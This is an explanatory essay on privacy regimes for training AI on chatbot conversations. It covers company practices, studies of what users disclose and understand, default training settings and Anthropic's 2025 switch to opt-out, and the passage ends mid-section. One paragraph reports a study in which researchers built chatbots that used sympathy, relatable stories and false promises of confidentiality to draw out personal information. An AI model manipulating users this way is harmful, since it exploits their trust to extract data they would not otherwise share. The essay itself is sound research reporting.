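# Notice and consent or default protection: which privacy rules should govern training AI on chatbot conversations

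## Chat logs, model training and the two kinds of privacy regime

A chatbot is a program that answers messages using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) run public chatbots and keep a chat log of each exchange, which includes the prompts, the replies, any uploaded files and any clicks on feedback buttons. Companies later use many of these logs to train new models. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, and her team read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six companies train on users' chats by default, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025).

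Privacy law has two broad ways to govern the training of AI on chatbot conversations. Under notice and consent, a company may use data as it has disclosed, and users protect themselves by choosing whether to agree, refuse or leave the service. Under default protection, the law bars a use unless a stated condition is met, so a user who does nothing is protected. Writers usually cite US federal law as the model of notice and consent, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the model of default protection. Companies do several things with a chat log at once, and how well this pairing fits depends on what those things are.

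### From a conversation to training data

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her left hand has been numb for two weeks. She adds that her husband was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in March, and asks whether her numbness and his illness could have the same cause. She attaches a photo of his clinic letter, which shows his name and date of birth. The reply reassures her, and she clicks the thumbs-up button. Her husband doesn't know about the conversation and hasn't agreed to any terms.

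The company stores the exchange. Retention means how long it keeps the log and for what purposes. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. If the woman clears the chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from her account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

Safety screening comes next or runs at the same time. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, check conversations for signs of prohibited use. A question about a numb hand would normally pass. If she went on to ask how many of her husband's tablets would be dangerous, a classifier might flag the chat, and a flag can change what the company may do with it. Anthropic lists flagging as a ground for using a conversation, separate from the user's permission, and that use may include training models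 for the team that enforces its rules. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compares providers' policies as of September 2025, when Anthropic kept flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven.

Sampling is the selection of logs for further work. A company with hundreds of millions of users has far more conversations than its staff can examine, so it might choose some at random or pick those in which the model did badly. Companies publish little about how they choose the sample, but more about whose conversations they exclude. OpenAI excludes business accounts by default, along with individuals who have opted out. However, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking a feedback button such as thumbs-up may send the entire conversation into training even when the user has opted out, which could include private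 details such as a husband's diagnosis.

De-identification removes or replaces details that point to a person. OpenAI (2025) described a filter, built with its own models, that masks personal information and can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. Such a filter should catch the husband's name and date of birth. It would probably leave the numb hand, the disease and the month of diagnosis, because a medical conversation without its medical content is of little use for training. Some of the six companies King's team studied say they de-identify chats before training, and others do not.

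Human review means a person reads the log. OpenAI allows this to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It may also send some content to outside firms for annotation, in which workers label or grade text. An annotator might judge whether the reply to the woman was medically sound, or write a better one.

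Only after this does training use begin, which means using the log to change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the process with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training the model's guesses are close to random, and small adjustments to the parameters over millions of sentences make the likely endings more probable. A chat log can enter this process in several ways:

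- In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair a prompt with a good reply and adjust the parameters so that the model becomes likelier to write that reply. The woman's question would be the prompt. The target could be the answer she liked, or an annotator's improved version.
- Preference training works from comparisons. Someone marks one of two replies as better, or a user's click does the marking, and the adjustment moves the model towards the preferred one.
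- Reinforcement learning can make do with the question alone. The model writes many new replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent.
- A safety classifier learns from labelled examples. Here the log trains a separate model, which sorts conversations and never talks to the woman or anyone else.

Companies seldom disclose on their public pages which of these a given chat is used for, though it matters to the husband. If the target reply in supervised fine-tuning repeats his diagnosis, the model is trained to write that diagnosis. When reinforcement learning uses only the question, the model is trained to answer it, and his details are probably less likely to resurface. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the sentences they train on. Mireshghallah and Li, however, point to a large body of research on memorisation, in which a model stores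 training text closely enough to reproduce it.

Personalisation uses a person's earlier chats to shape later replies to the same person, for instance by remembering the numb hand. Unlike training, it does not require any change to the model's parameters. OpenAI's privacy policy lists providing, improving and personalising its services as separate purposes, and its temporary chats reflect this separation. If the woman had chosen a temporary chat, OpenAI would not have trained on the conversation or added it to her stored memories. It could still have kept a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes and, if she had left personalisation on, used older memories in its replies. In an ordinary chat with the training setting off, storage and memory would both continue, and staff could still read the log in an abuse investigation.

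Companies decide how specific these controls are. OpenAI once tied chat history to the training setting, so a user who refused training also lost her saved history. According to Mireshghallah and Li, it separated the two only in April 2024. A law can also distinguish between uses of data, or fail to. King gives the example of a user who asks for low-sugar recipes. The system infers that she is in poor health, she starts to see advertisements for medicines, and the inference may reach an insurer. King presented this as a plausible scenario, not a documented case. The harm in it comes from profiling, so a ban on training use alone would not prevent it.

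### What the two regimes require

Under notice and consent, the company publishes a policy disclosing that it trains on chats. The woman can then read it, change a setting, or go elsewhere, and if she does none of these, the company may train on her log. Under default protection, the company must first satisfy a legal condition, whether or not she has read anything.

The GDPR requires one of six legal bases for any use of personal data, and the person's consent is only one of them. OpenAI relies on another, legitimate interest, for the personal information in its training data. This basis allows use without consent if the interest is lawful, the use is necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh the interest.

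Opt-in and opt-out are narrower terms than notice and consent and default protection. Under opt-in, a company may use a chat log only after the user agrees, while under opt-out it may use the log unless the user objects. A notice-and-consent regime can contain opt-in rules, and a company that relies on legitimate interest under the GDPR may train on an opt-out basis if it can show that users' interests and rights do not override its own interests.

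Privacy laws also differ in scope. Sectoral law covers one industry or type of data at a time, as US federal law does with credit reports, bank records and video rentals. Omnibus law covers nearly all handling of personal data in both the public and private sectors. Under a sectoral system, the husband's diagnosis can have strong protection in his neurologist's files but much less in a chatbot's logs after his wife types it in.

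### Fair information principles in America

The American privacy tradition began with worries about government computers, and its first proposal was more demanding than the one it ended with. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) that had heard more than 100 witnesses, laid down five principles. No organisation may keep secret systems of personal records. People must be able to find out what their records contain and how they are used, to prevent information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and to correct their records. Organisations must keep their data reliable and guard against misuse.

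The committee wanted Congress to enact these principles for every automated system of personal data, with criminal penalties and civil remedies, which would have created an omnibus law. It saw nothing unfair in trading some privacy for a service, provided that "both parties to the exchange should participate in setting the terms". The woman with the numb hand has no part in setting the terms. She gave her information to get an answer, and training a commercial model is arguably another purpose. But the principle on reuse requires only "a way" for people to prevent it, and does not settle what happens to someone who never uses that way.

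Congress did less than the committee asked. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already regulated credit bureaus, and the Privacy Act of 1974, according to History News Network, placed duties on federal agencies, but neither law covered most companies. When people began shopping online in the 1990s, protecting their privacy fell to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

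Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998), in *Privacy Online*, the FTC's report to Congress, condensed the earlier codes into notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. The FTC (1999) traced this list back to the HEW committee, but notice had become the most fundamental principle. Choice applied to secondary uses, meaning those beyond what the transaction needs, and the FTC's staff counted both opt-in and opt-out as choice. The agency preferred that industry regulate itself, but its own survey of more than 1,400 websites found that upwards of 85% collected personal information, while only 14% of a random sample of commercial sites gave any notice of what they did with it. The industry codes the FTC gathered offered adults only opt-out.

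By 2000 a majority of the commissioners had lost patience and asked Congress to make notice, choice, access and security compulsory. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called this an "unwarranted reversal". Congress passed no such general law, so the FTC kept relying on its power against deception. According to *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law* (Schwartz and Peifer, 2017), the agency treats a company's privacy statement as notice and the customer's handing over of data as consent, then pursues the company if it breaks its word or defies a reasonable customer's expectations. The paper calls this consent a "legal fiction" because most people never read the statement, but grants that the fiction lets the agency police the market. This approach would do little for the woman, since a company that openly discloses training on chats has broken no promise to her.

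### The European line

European legislators had similar fears about computers and responded early with general statutes. West Germany passed a federal data protection law in 1977, and France followed in 1978. In 1983 the German Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on a national census, recognised a right to informational self-determination, which is a person's authority over what others learn and do with information about her. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required member states to pass data protection laws that followed a common model. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has bound member states since 2009, contains an explicit right to data protection. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced the Directive on 25 May 2018 and applies directly in every member state.

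Much of the content of European data protection law is the same as in the American codes. Gellman (2025) writes in his history, *Fair Information Practices*, that fair information practices are the policy behind many national privacy laws and that countries have converged on them since the late 1970s. The Charter's requirement that organisations process data for specified purposes closely resembles the HEW committee's principle on reuse. But Europe gave these practices general legal force and reversed the starting point. As Schwartz and Peifer explain, US law permits any processing of personal data unless some law limits it, while EU law requires a legal basis first. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that there can be an interference with the right to private life even if the information was not sensitive and the person suffered no harm.

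### Dignity, liberty and the privacy consumer

Shared privacy principles became general law in Europe but not in the United States, and Whitman (2004), in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, traces the split to different ideals. Continental European law protects dignity, above all a person's control over how she appears to others, and mainly against the media, while American law protects liberty, mainly against state intrusion into the home. On this reading, the husband's complaint concerns dignity if a stranger at an annotation firm reads about his illness, and liberty if the police demand the log.

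Whitman insists that the difference is relative and that both places have both kinds of protection. His evidence comes mainly from France and Germany, and the central injury in his account is public exposure, which limits how far his idea applies. Training on a chat exposes the husband to the public only if a model later reproduces what it learned, although Whitman accepts that any organisation that gathers and spreads information can threaten dignity.

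Schwartz and Peifer's contrast applies more directly to chatbot conversations than Whitman's does. In the EU the individual is a "data subject", who holds a fundamental right against private companies as well as governments. In the US she is a "privacy consumer", who trades personal data in a market where the law protects her against deception and unfairness. The US Constitution gives her almost no protection against companies, and it sometimes helps them. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions. Schwartz and Peifer also differ from Whitman on the history. They present European data rights as largely a lesson that Italy and Germany drew from fascism. Whitman thinks these rights developed over a much longer period, as the respect that courts once reserved for aristocrats was slowly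 extended to everybody, and he argues that the fascist years advanced this process.

Schwartz and Peifer find that European law limits the role of consent, contrary to the usual labels. The GDPR restricts "tying", the practice of making a contract depend on data uses that the contract does not need, and puts some interests beyond individual bargaining. In the US, companies can generally collect and use data without consent unless a sectoral law forbids it. State law has changed since Schwartz and Peifer wrote in 2017. King's team worked from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which they regard as the most comprehensive privacy law in the country and which binds all six developers.

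### Who sets the default

*Privacy in Atlantis* (Kang and Buchner, 2004) presents the dispute as a dialogue between "market-talk" and "dignity-talk" and lists consent among their core similarities. Market-talk describes what dignity-talk calls consent as the initial allocation, meaning who holds the entitlement before bargaining starts.

Somebody always makes that allocation. If the woman never opens her settings page, an existing rule determines whether her log goes into the training pool. Landesberg and colleagues thought that websites could avoid the problem by making visitors state their preferences before entering. But somebody still has to decide that the site must ask, and a rule is still needed for the visitor who closes the window without answering.

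In a notice-and-consent regime, the company decides whether to train on chats by default. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if users had submitted them for that purpose. It then began training on them unless the user opted out, and no US legislator or court was involved in the change. A company in the EU might also choose an opt-out, but it has to justify that choice under a legal test, and a regulator or court can find that it fails.

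Defaults also differ in how much effort it takes to change them. Mireshghallah and Li describe how Gemini users who wanted to opt out had to go to a general Google account page and find the right control among those for dozens of other services. If the switch were in the chat window, more people would probably opt out. Effort also matters when a law requires opt-in, because if a company can get agreement with one hurried tap, users may give up the protective default on the first screen.

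## Notice: what users disclose, what they are told and what they understand

A user's tap on a chatbot's first screen is a choice about training only if she knows what it allows. She has to see the notice before she types, understand it, and be able to tell from it what the company may later do with her words. Opt-in rules depend on effective notice as much as opt-out rules do, and the GDPR requires companies to explain how they use data even when they do not rely on consent. But notice and consent depends on it most, because a user who misses or misreads the disclosure has little other protection.

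### What people type into chatbots

The most direct evidence comes from real conversations. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of one million exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Its collectors gave people free access to the models in return for permission to share their chats. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address. They used a commercial tool to detect personal identifiers and GPT-4 to label each conversation by task and sensitive topic. They checked 20 predictions for each label by hand and dropped the labels that were right less than 70% of the time.

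Over 70% of queries contained a detected identifier, most often the name of a person or organisation, even though WildChat's curators had already removed some. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive matter that a search for identifiers would miss, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Identifiers appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where users were probably thinking about the wording or the bug, not privacy.

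The 70% figure overstates the problem in some ways. The detector counted characters in stories as people and mistook pieces of code for web addresses. Some people may also have chosen WildChat because it hid their activity from OpenAI, which would skew the dataset towards things they wanted to hide. But the detector also missed some personal disclosures, such as one user's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk.

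People report disclosing less to chatbots than the logs suggest. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in June and July 2024. Among those who used one in their leisure time, 24% reported sharing sensitive information and 37% said they never did. Grosse and Ebert suspect that people underreport, because someone who tells a chatbot she is suffering from depression and asks what to do may not think of this as sharing sensitive data. In a 2026 survey commissioned by DuckDuckGo, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had told nobody else, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and did not weight the results, so the number is only a rough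 guide.

People seem to reveal more in a chat than in a form. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) had 41 people answer scripted questions about a pet, a graduation or a morning routine, once in an online form and once in a chat. The chat answers averaged 15 points on a scale of how much they revealed, against 12 for the form. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* reports that researchers there built chatbots designed to extract personal information and tested them on 502 people. The most effective ones offered sympathy, told relatable stories and promised confidentiality, and users had little awareness of the risk. Commercial chatbots do not have that goal, but they often have the same sympathetic manner, and privacy notices have to counteract its effect.

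### Where companies put the facts

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford analyzed 28 documents to learn what a diligent reader could discover. They began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened new accounts and collected the documents linked at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. Team members coded everything by hand, and a colleague reviewed each coding. Their main yardstick was California's privacy act, under which a privacy policy should describe a company's practices comprehensively. This method can show what companies disclosed at that time, but not what they did with the logs.

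In nearly every case, the team found practices in secondary documents that the main policy left out. To understand how OpenAI handles chats, they had to code six documents: the privacy policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. The secondary documents often contained details users would want to know, including how chats feed into training and whether people read them. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about revisions to the secondary documents.

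Even the paper's best-known finding, that all six companies train on chats by default, depends in Amazon's case on a notice outside its main policies. The privacy policies of Amazon and its cloud business do not mention training on chats, so the paper's table codes Amazon as "not specified". The text still counts Amazon with the other five because a notice in its Nova chatbot says the company may review and keep interactions to develop and improve its services, including AI models. That is a fair reading, but the evidence is weaker than for OpenAI or Microsoft because Amazon may not be doing what it reserves the right to do.

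The paper is also inconsistent about Google. Its table records a way to opt out, but its text groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way to do so. Five researchers working from a coding scheme wrote the paper, and an ordinary user would probably do worse.

The documents contained little about removing personal details. Only Microsoft listed what it removes from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and sensitive personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic said only that they may de-identify data, and Amazon, Google and Meta did not say whether they do. King and colleagues accept that a company may remove such details without mentioning it in its policies, and OpenAI has described its masking filter elsewhere. But a user deciding whether to upload a clinic letter could not tell from most of the documents whether their details would be removed before training.

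In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared the policies, help pages and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using material he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. He found that the details with the most practical effect often appear in help pages and in prompts inside the product. All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface warns users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

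At least two of the providers also let a feedback click override the training opt-out without warning users when they click. Christakis describes the overall picture as opacity, not abuse. Like King's team, he worked from the public record and did not audit the companies' internal practices. Where the two studies overlap, they agree that the facts are mostly public but that users would seldom see them when they matter.

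### What it takes to read a policy

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. The policies averaged 3,346 words, 53.6% more than the average for general software policies in March 2019.

To measure difficulty they used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a text requires:

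grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The median readability score for chatbot policies in 2025 was 15.74, roughly the level of a student finishing university, compared with 13.2 for general software policies in 2019. A text with 20 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about 15.8. Tao and colleagues also counted sentences containing at least one word from a published list of obfuscating terms, such as "might" and "sometimes". About 75% of sentences in chatbot policies did in 2025, down from 81% in 2023. The share in general software policies was already 72% in 2021, so chatbot companies mostly carried this vagueness over from earlier software policies.

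These comparisons are limited because the baselines date from before ChatGPT, and policies of every kind may have grown since. Tao and colleagues also left out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover each company's whole business. And the formula measures only word and sentence length. "We train on your chats" would score as very easy to read, but a reader who does not know what training does to a model would learn little from it.

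For someone who uses one chatbot, finding the right page and working out what it means is a greater burden than the time spent reading. Anthropic alone had 24 help articles among the supplementary documents that Tao and colleagues counted. An average chatbot policy takes about 14 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, which is not much to ask of a person who is about to describe her husband's illness. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that American internet users would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy policies of the sites they visited. King and colleagues still cite that figure, but it covers a great many websites and should not be applied to someone who uses one chatbot.

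### What users know and expect

An opt-out depends on users knowing that a company can use their inputs to improve a model, and most regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know this. When asked, 53.8% did not know whether a company could do so, 35.8% knew that it could, and 10.5% believed that it could not. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, while 76.5% were unsure. About 70% of respondents had a university degree, so users in general may well know less. However, the survey is from mid-2024, and publicity since then, including coverage of Anthropic's change in 2025, may have made some people more aware.

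Users who know about training can still misunderstand it. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 UK users. Many were wrong about what opting out or deleting data would achieve, and only 7% had opted out, as Tao and colleagues report. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes an earlier interview study in which people assumed that a chatbot works like a search engine and did not understand the risk of memorisation. Such a person could read an accurate notice about improving models and imagine something harmless, such as a better index of web pages.

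The claim that 76% of chatbot users lack a basic understanding of the privacy risks has a weak basis. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, attributes it to a UK study, the one by Ive and colleagues that compared chats with forms. The team recruited its 41 participants, mostly students, staff and alumni, by convenience and word of mouth in academic computer science circles. The 76% appears in the abstract, but the results don't show how it was calculated. The closest match is a question about the steps people take to protect their privacy when using chatbots, where 32% took none and 44% took only a limited number, which adds up to 76%.

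If that is where the figure comes from, it measures what people do, not what they understand. The same people were fairly aware of privacy risks. Of the three risks listed, 71% recognised at least two and only 5% recognised none. Ive and colleagues think awareness among their participants, who work closely with AI, is an upper bound, so the wider public could be much less informed, though a sample of 41 cannot show how much less. Grosse and Ebert's survey is better evidence, but for the narrower claim that most regular users in 2024 did not know whether companies could train on their chats.

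Surveys suggest that people want more protection than the companies' defaults give. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information, and only 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising, according to Christakis. The 45% who opposed storage would presumably also oppose training on the data, but the survey does not show what the other 55% think about training. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive.

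People still confide in chatbots. A Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers, which Christakis also cites, found that 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Their continued use is poor evidence that they accept training, because most of Grosse and Ebert's respondents did not know the terms. If users did know them, defenders of notice and consent could argue convincingly that people value the answer more than the privacy.

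### Whether a reader could foresee the use

A user could read and understand every disclosure and still not know what will happen to her words, partly because the verb "improve" is ambiguous. It can cover fixing a fault, measuring how people use a feature, training a safety classifier or training the next chatbot. Christakis recommends that companies separate these uses in both their disclosures and their controls. OpenAI's training setting is clearer than most, because its label, "Improve the model for everyone", is followed by a plain statement that OpenAI may use the person's content to train its models. King and colleagues object that the label plays on guilt by presenting a company's commercial interest as a favour to other people, and that such appeals leave out the risks.

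Stating the risks well would be hard because, as King and colleagues note, it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data on a model, although research suggests that the risk from including it is above zero. An honest notice could tell the woman that her husband's diagnosis will probably never resurface, but that nobody can promise it won't.

Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a consumer chat would leak to other users. Every reply described the risk as very or extremely low and then recommended precautions, such as giving a new concept a code name or moving sensitive work to a model on one's own computer. Christakis regards this advice as an admission that users do not have the confidentiality they expect. The replies are weak evidence of what companies do, because a chatbot's answer is generated text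 and not a statement of policy. But many users would naturally ask the chatbot about this risk, and the answer would leave them unsure.

Notices also change after people have read them. Tao and colleagues found 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every eleven weeks. They attributed changes across the industry mainly to product launches and pressure from regulators. Some edits weaken a commitment by changing a single word. Mistral, a French developer, once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal data from its training material, and later changed this to "good practices".

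Disclosures about who receives the data have a similar weakness. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 chatbot services it studied shared data with third parties, but only 8 privacy policies named any specific recipient, so readers of most of the policies could not have predicted where the data went. This sharing is separate from training use, and much of it serves routine purposes such as error monitoring, but it is one of the few cases in which researchers could compare disclosures with observed behaviour.

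### Short notices at the moment of typing

Defenders of notice can answer that these are objections to long documents, not to notice itself. A sentence in the chat window, shown when someone is about to send a diagnosis, would reach people who never open a privacy policy. King and colleagues partly agree, saying that clear explanations linked from where people use the chatbot may be more noticeable, even if readers must still follow a trail of documents for the full account. Mireshghallah and colleagues propose software on the user's device that would detect personal details and warn the user before the message is sent.

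*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel inside a chatbot. Seven participants said it had made them think more about what they send. One had used ChatGPT for emails without checking them for private information, and now removed or faked such details where possible. This is thin evidence that such a panel changes what people disclose, because a few people were describing their own intentions just after a study that had them censor data. It is unknown whether they kept it up when tired, worried or in a hurry.

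The figures from *Trust No Bot* suggest that a warning triggered by identifiers would appear on over 70% of queries, and people would probably learn to dismiss it. It would also miss many of the most revealing messages, which contain no identifiers. A better classifier could look for sensitive topics, but it would need to distinguish a novelist's sick character from a user's sick husband.

Ive and colleagues found that knowing about privacy did not reliably make people careful, and some of the more expert participants disclosed freely. This is limited evidence against notices, because the researchers had truthfully assured everyone that the conversations would stay on local machines and that the team would anonymise them, so it was reasonable for participants to relax. A friendly tone or a well-known brand could have the same effect on people who have received no such assurance, which would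 be worrying, but the study did not test that.

Christakis objects to relying on warnings. He argues that telling users not to share sensitive information, while the product invites them to, shifts responsibility onto them, and he cites a report on ChatGPT by the EU's data protection authorities in support. Gemini's warning is the most candid of the five he examined, but a user with a health question could not follow it and still ask it, because the question itself contains sensitive information. Christakis would prefer that companies offer a protected mode for health conversations.

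A timely notice would be more useful if users could act on it. If a line saying that the company may train on this chat appeared next to a button that opens a temporary one, she could ask her question without allowing the company to train on it. She would still have to notice the line and care enough to press the button while frightened about her hand. The notice would also not inform her husband, whose name and date of birth are in the photo.

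## The default setting: how opt-in and opt-out decide whose conversations are used

A temporary chat button helps only the people who press it. The default determines what happens to everyone else's chats. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported in September that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations unless the user objects.

### Current settings at six chatbots

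The table below is based on the companies' help pages and notices, mainly OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and pages from Microsoft, Meta and Grok's developer, xAI (2025). People can also use Grok inside the social network X, which has a separate setting. xAI's page dates from May 2025, so the menus it describes may have changed.

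| Chatbot | Company | Trains on consumer chats by default? | How a user refuses | What the refusal leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes, on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or file a request in the privacy portal | Conversations the user rates; sessions in a special-access programme for cybersecurity work; voice mode and some coding data, which have their own switches |
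| Claude | Anthropic | Yes, unless the user switches it off at sign-up or later | Turn off the model-improvement setting | Conversations the user rates; chats flagged for safety review; training already under way or finished |
| Gemini | Google | Yes, for adults | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Feedback, together with the last 24 hours of chats; human review for safety; anonymised data |
| Copilot | Microsoft | Yes, for signed-in adults in most countries | Turn off two switches, one for text and one for voice | Other product improvement, advertising, safety and security |
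| Meta AI | Meta | Yes | Opt out, in Europe and Brazil only; elsewhere, use Incognito Chat | Outside Europe and Brazil, every ordinary chat |
| Grok | xAI and X | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model" in the app or on the website, and a separate setting on X | Conversations the user rates; signed-out use in some regions; what a deployed model learns from normal use of X |

Meta gives most of its users the least choice. Its public description of its training data lists people's interactions with its AI features as a source and mentions no way to refuse. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, and PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that Americans still could not. In April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train on Europeans' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI unless they objected (Fortune, 2025).

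Since May 2026 Meta has also offered Incognito Chat. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), these chats run in a secure environment that Meta says it cannot access, and nothing is saved. Outsiders have questioned the mechanism that is supposed to let them verify this. An American user can protect a conversation if she remembers to use Incognito Chat, but she appears to have no setting that protects all her conversations.

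Google's Keep Activity setting controls both training and saved history. Google (2025) described it, under an earlier name, as on by default for adults. A user who turns it off stops Google from training on her future chats, but those chats also won't appear in her history, and some connected apps stop working. Google does not use audio, video and screen recordings to improve its services unless the user agrees, so the same product has an opt-in rule for recordings and an opt-out rule for typed text.

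Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether opting out covers past conversations. According to the newer page, opting out excludes only future conversations from training. According to an older Microsoft FAQ, it would exclude past, present and future conversations within 30 days. The FAQ also lists groups whose chats Microsoft never uses for training, including under-18s, people who aren't signed in, and users in six countries, among them Brazil and South Korea.

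An opt-out also has to stay in effect. In September 2026, people on the forum Hacker News reported that they had turned off ChatGPT's training setting and later found it on again, in some cases after updating the app or changing plans. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, collected these reports and noted that several other users, many of them in the EU, said their settings had stayed off for months or years. OpenAI staff rejected a separate complaint that users must opt out in two places, since either is enough, and one said the company takes great care over privacy. Nobody from OpenAI explained why the settings had changed. The thread attracted people with a grievance, so it can't show how common the problem is, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did this on purpose. Still, the user who started the thread had written down the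 date they opted out, which few people would think to do.

### Feedback clicks that override a refusal

As with ChatGPT, clicking a feedback button in Claude, Gemini or Grok can send a conversation into training even after the user has refused to allow it. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID, and may then train on it. X advises people who object to this not to send feedback.

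Google's exception covers more than the conversation the user rated. If a user submits feedback while Keep Activity is off, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, along with any files in them, and specially trained teams review the material. Under this wording, a woman who asked about her husband's illness in the morning and rated a recipe that evening could send both chats to reviewers.

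Companies have a reasonable case for wanting the chat as well as the click. A thumbs-down is useless to a developer who can't see the question and the answer, and the user did choose to send it. But she also chose, earlier and more deliberately, to keep her chats out of training, and most people would take a thumbs-up to mean only that the answer was good. OpenAI's page on sharing data from its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, shows a feedback form that addresses this with a note that OpenAI may use the current chat for training. A similar note beside every consumer feedback button would take very little effort to add.

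### Consumer and business accounts

The same companies reverse the default for organisations. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI also do not train on business customers' conversations by default. On OpenAI's API dashboard, an organisation's staff cannot send feedback until the account's owner turns the feature on. Anthropic's protection is weaker here, because the company may train on a business conversation if someone clicks a feedback button.

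By default, if an administrator at the husband's clinic pastes his letter into a business account to get a summary, the letter stays out of training, but if his wife uploads a photo of it from her personal account, it is used for training.

The AI Downside objects that large customers, who have lawyers and procurement departments, are protected by default, while individuals have to find the setting that turns training off. It calls privacy a function of how much the customer pays. Payment doesn't fully explain the difference, because subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max pay and still start with training on, though Microsoft does not train on the Copilot chats that Personal and Family subscribers have in its Microsoft 365 apps. Bargaining power probably explains more. A hospital or bank owes duties to the people in its files, and it can refuse to sign a contract that lets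 a supplier train on those files.

The split weakens any claim that a chatbot company cannot operate with an opt-in rule, since these companies do so for all their business customers. A defender of that claim could reply that the companies can do this because consumers supply the conversations, and that a company with an opt-in rule for everyone would have far fewer to train on.

### Anthropic's change from opt-in to opt-out

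Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had explicitly enabled it, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a comparison of its old and new policies for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic introduced the opt-out rule on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025). The rule covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions from those accounts, but not commercial, government or education customers.

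New users were to choose during sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up, according to a report in The Verge copied on techyes. It had the heading "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" in large letters and a big black "Accept" button at the bottom. Below the button, smaller print mentioned allowing the use of chats and coding sessions to train Anthropic's models, with a switch that was already on. Users who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training.

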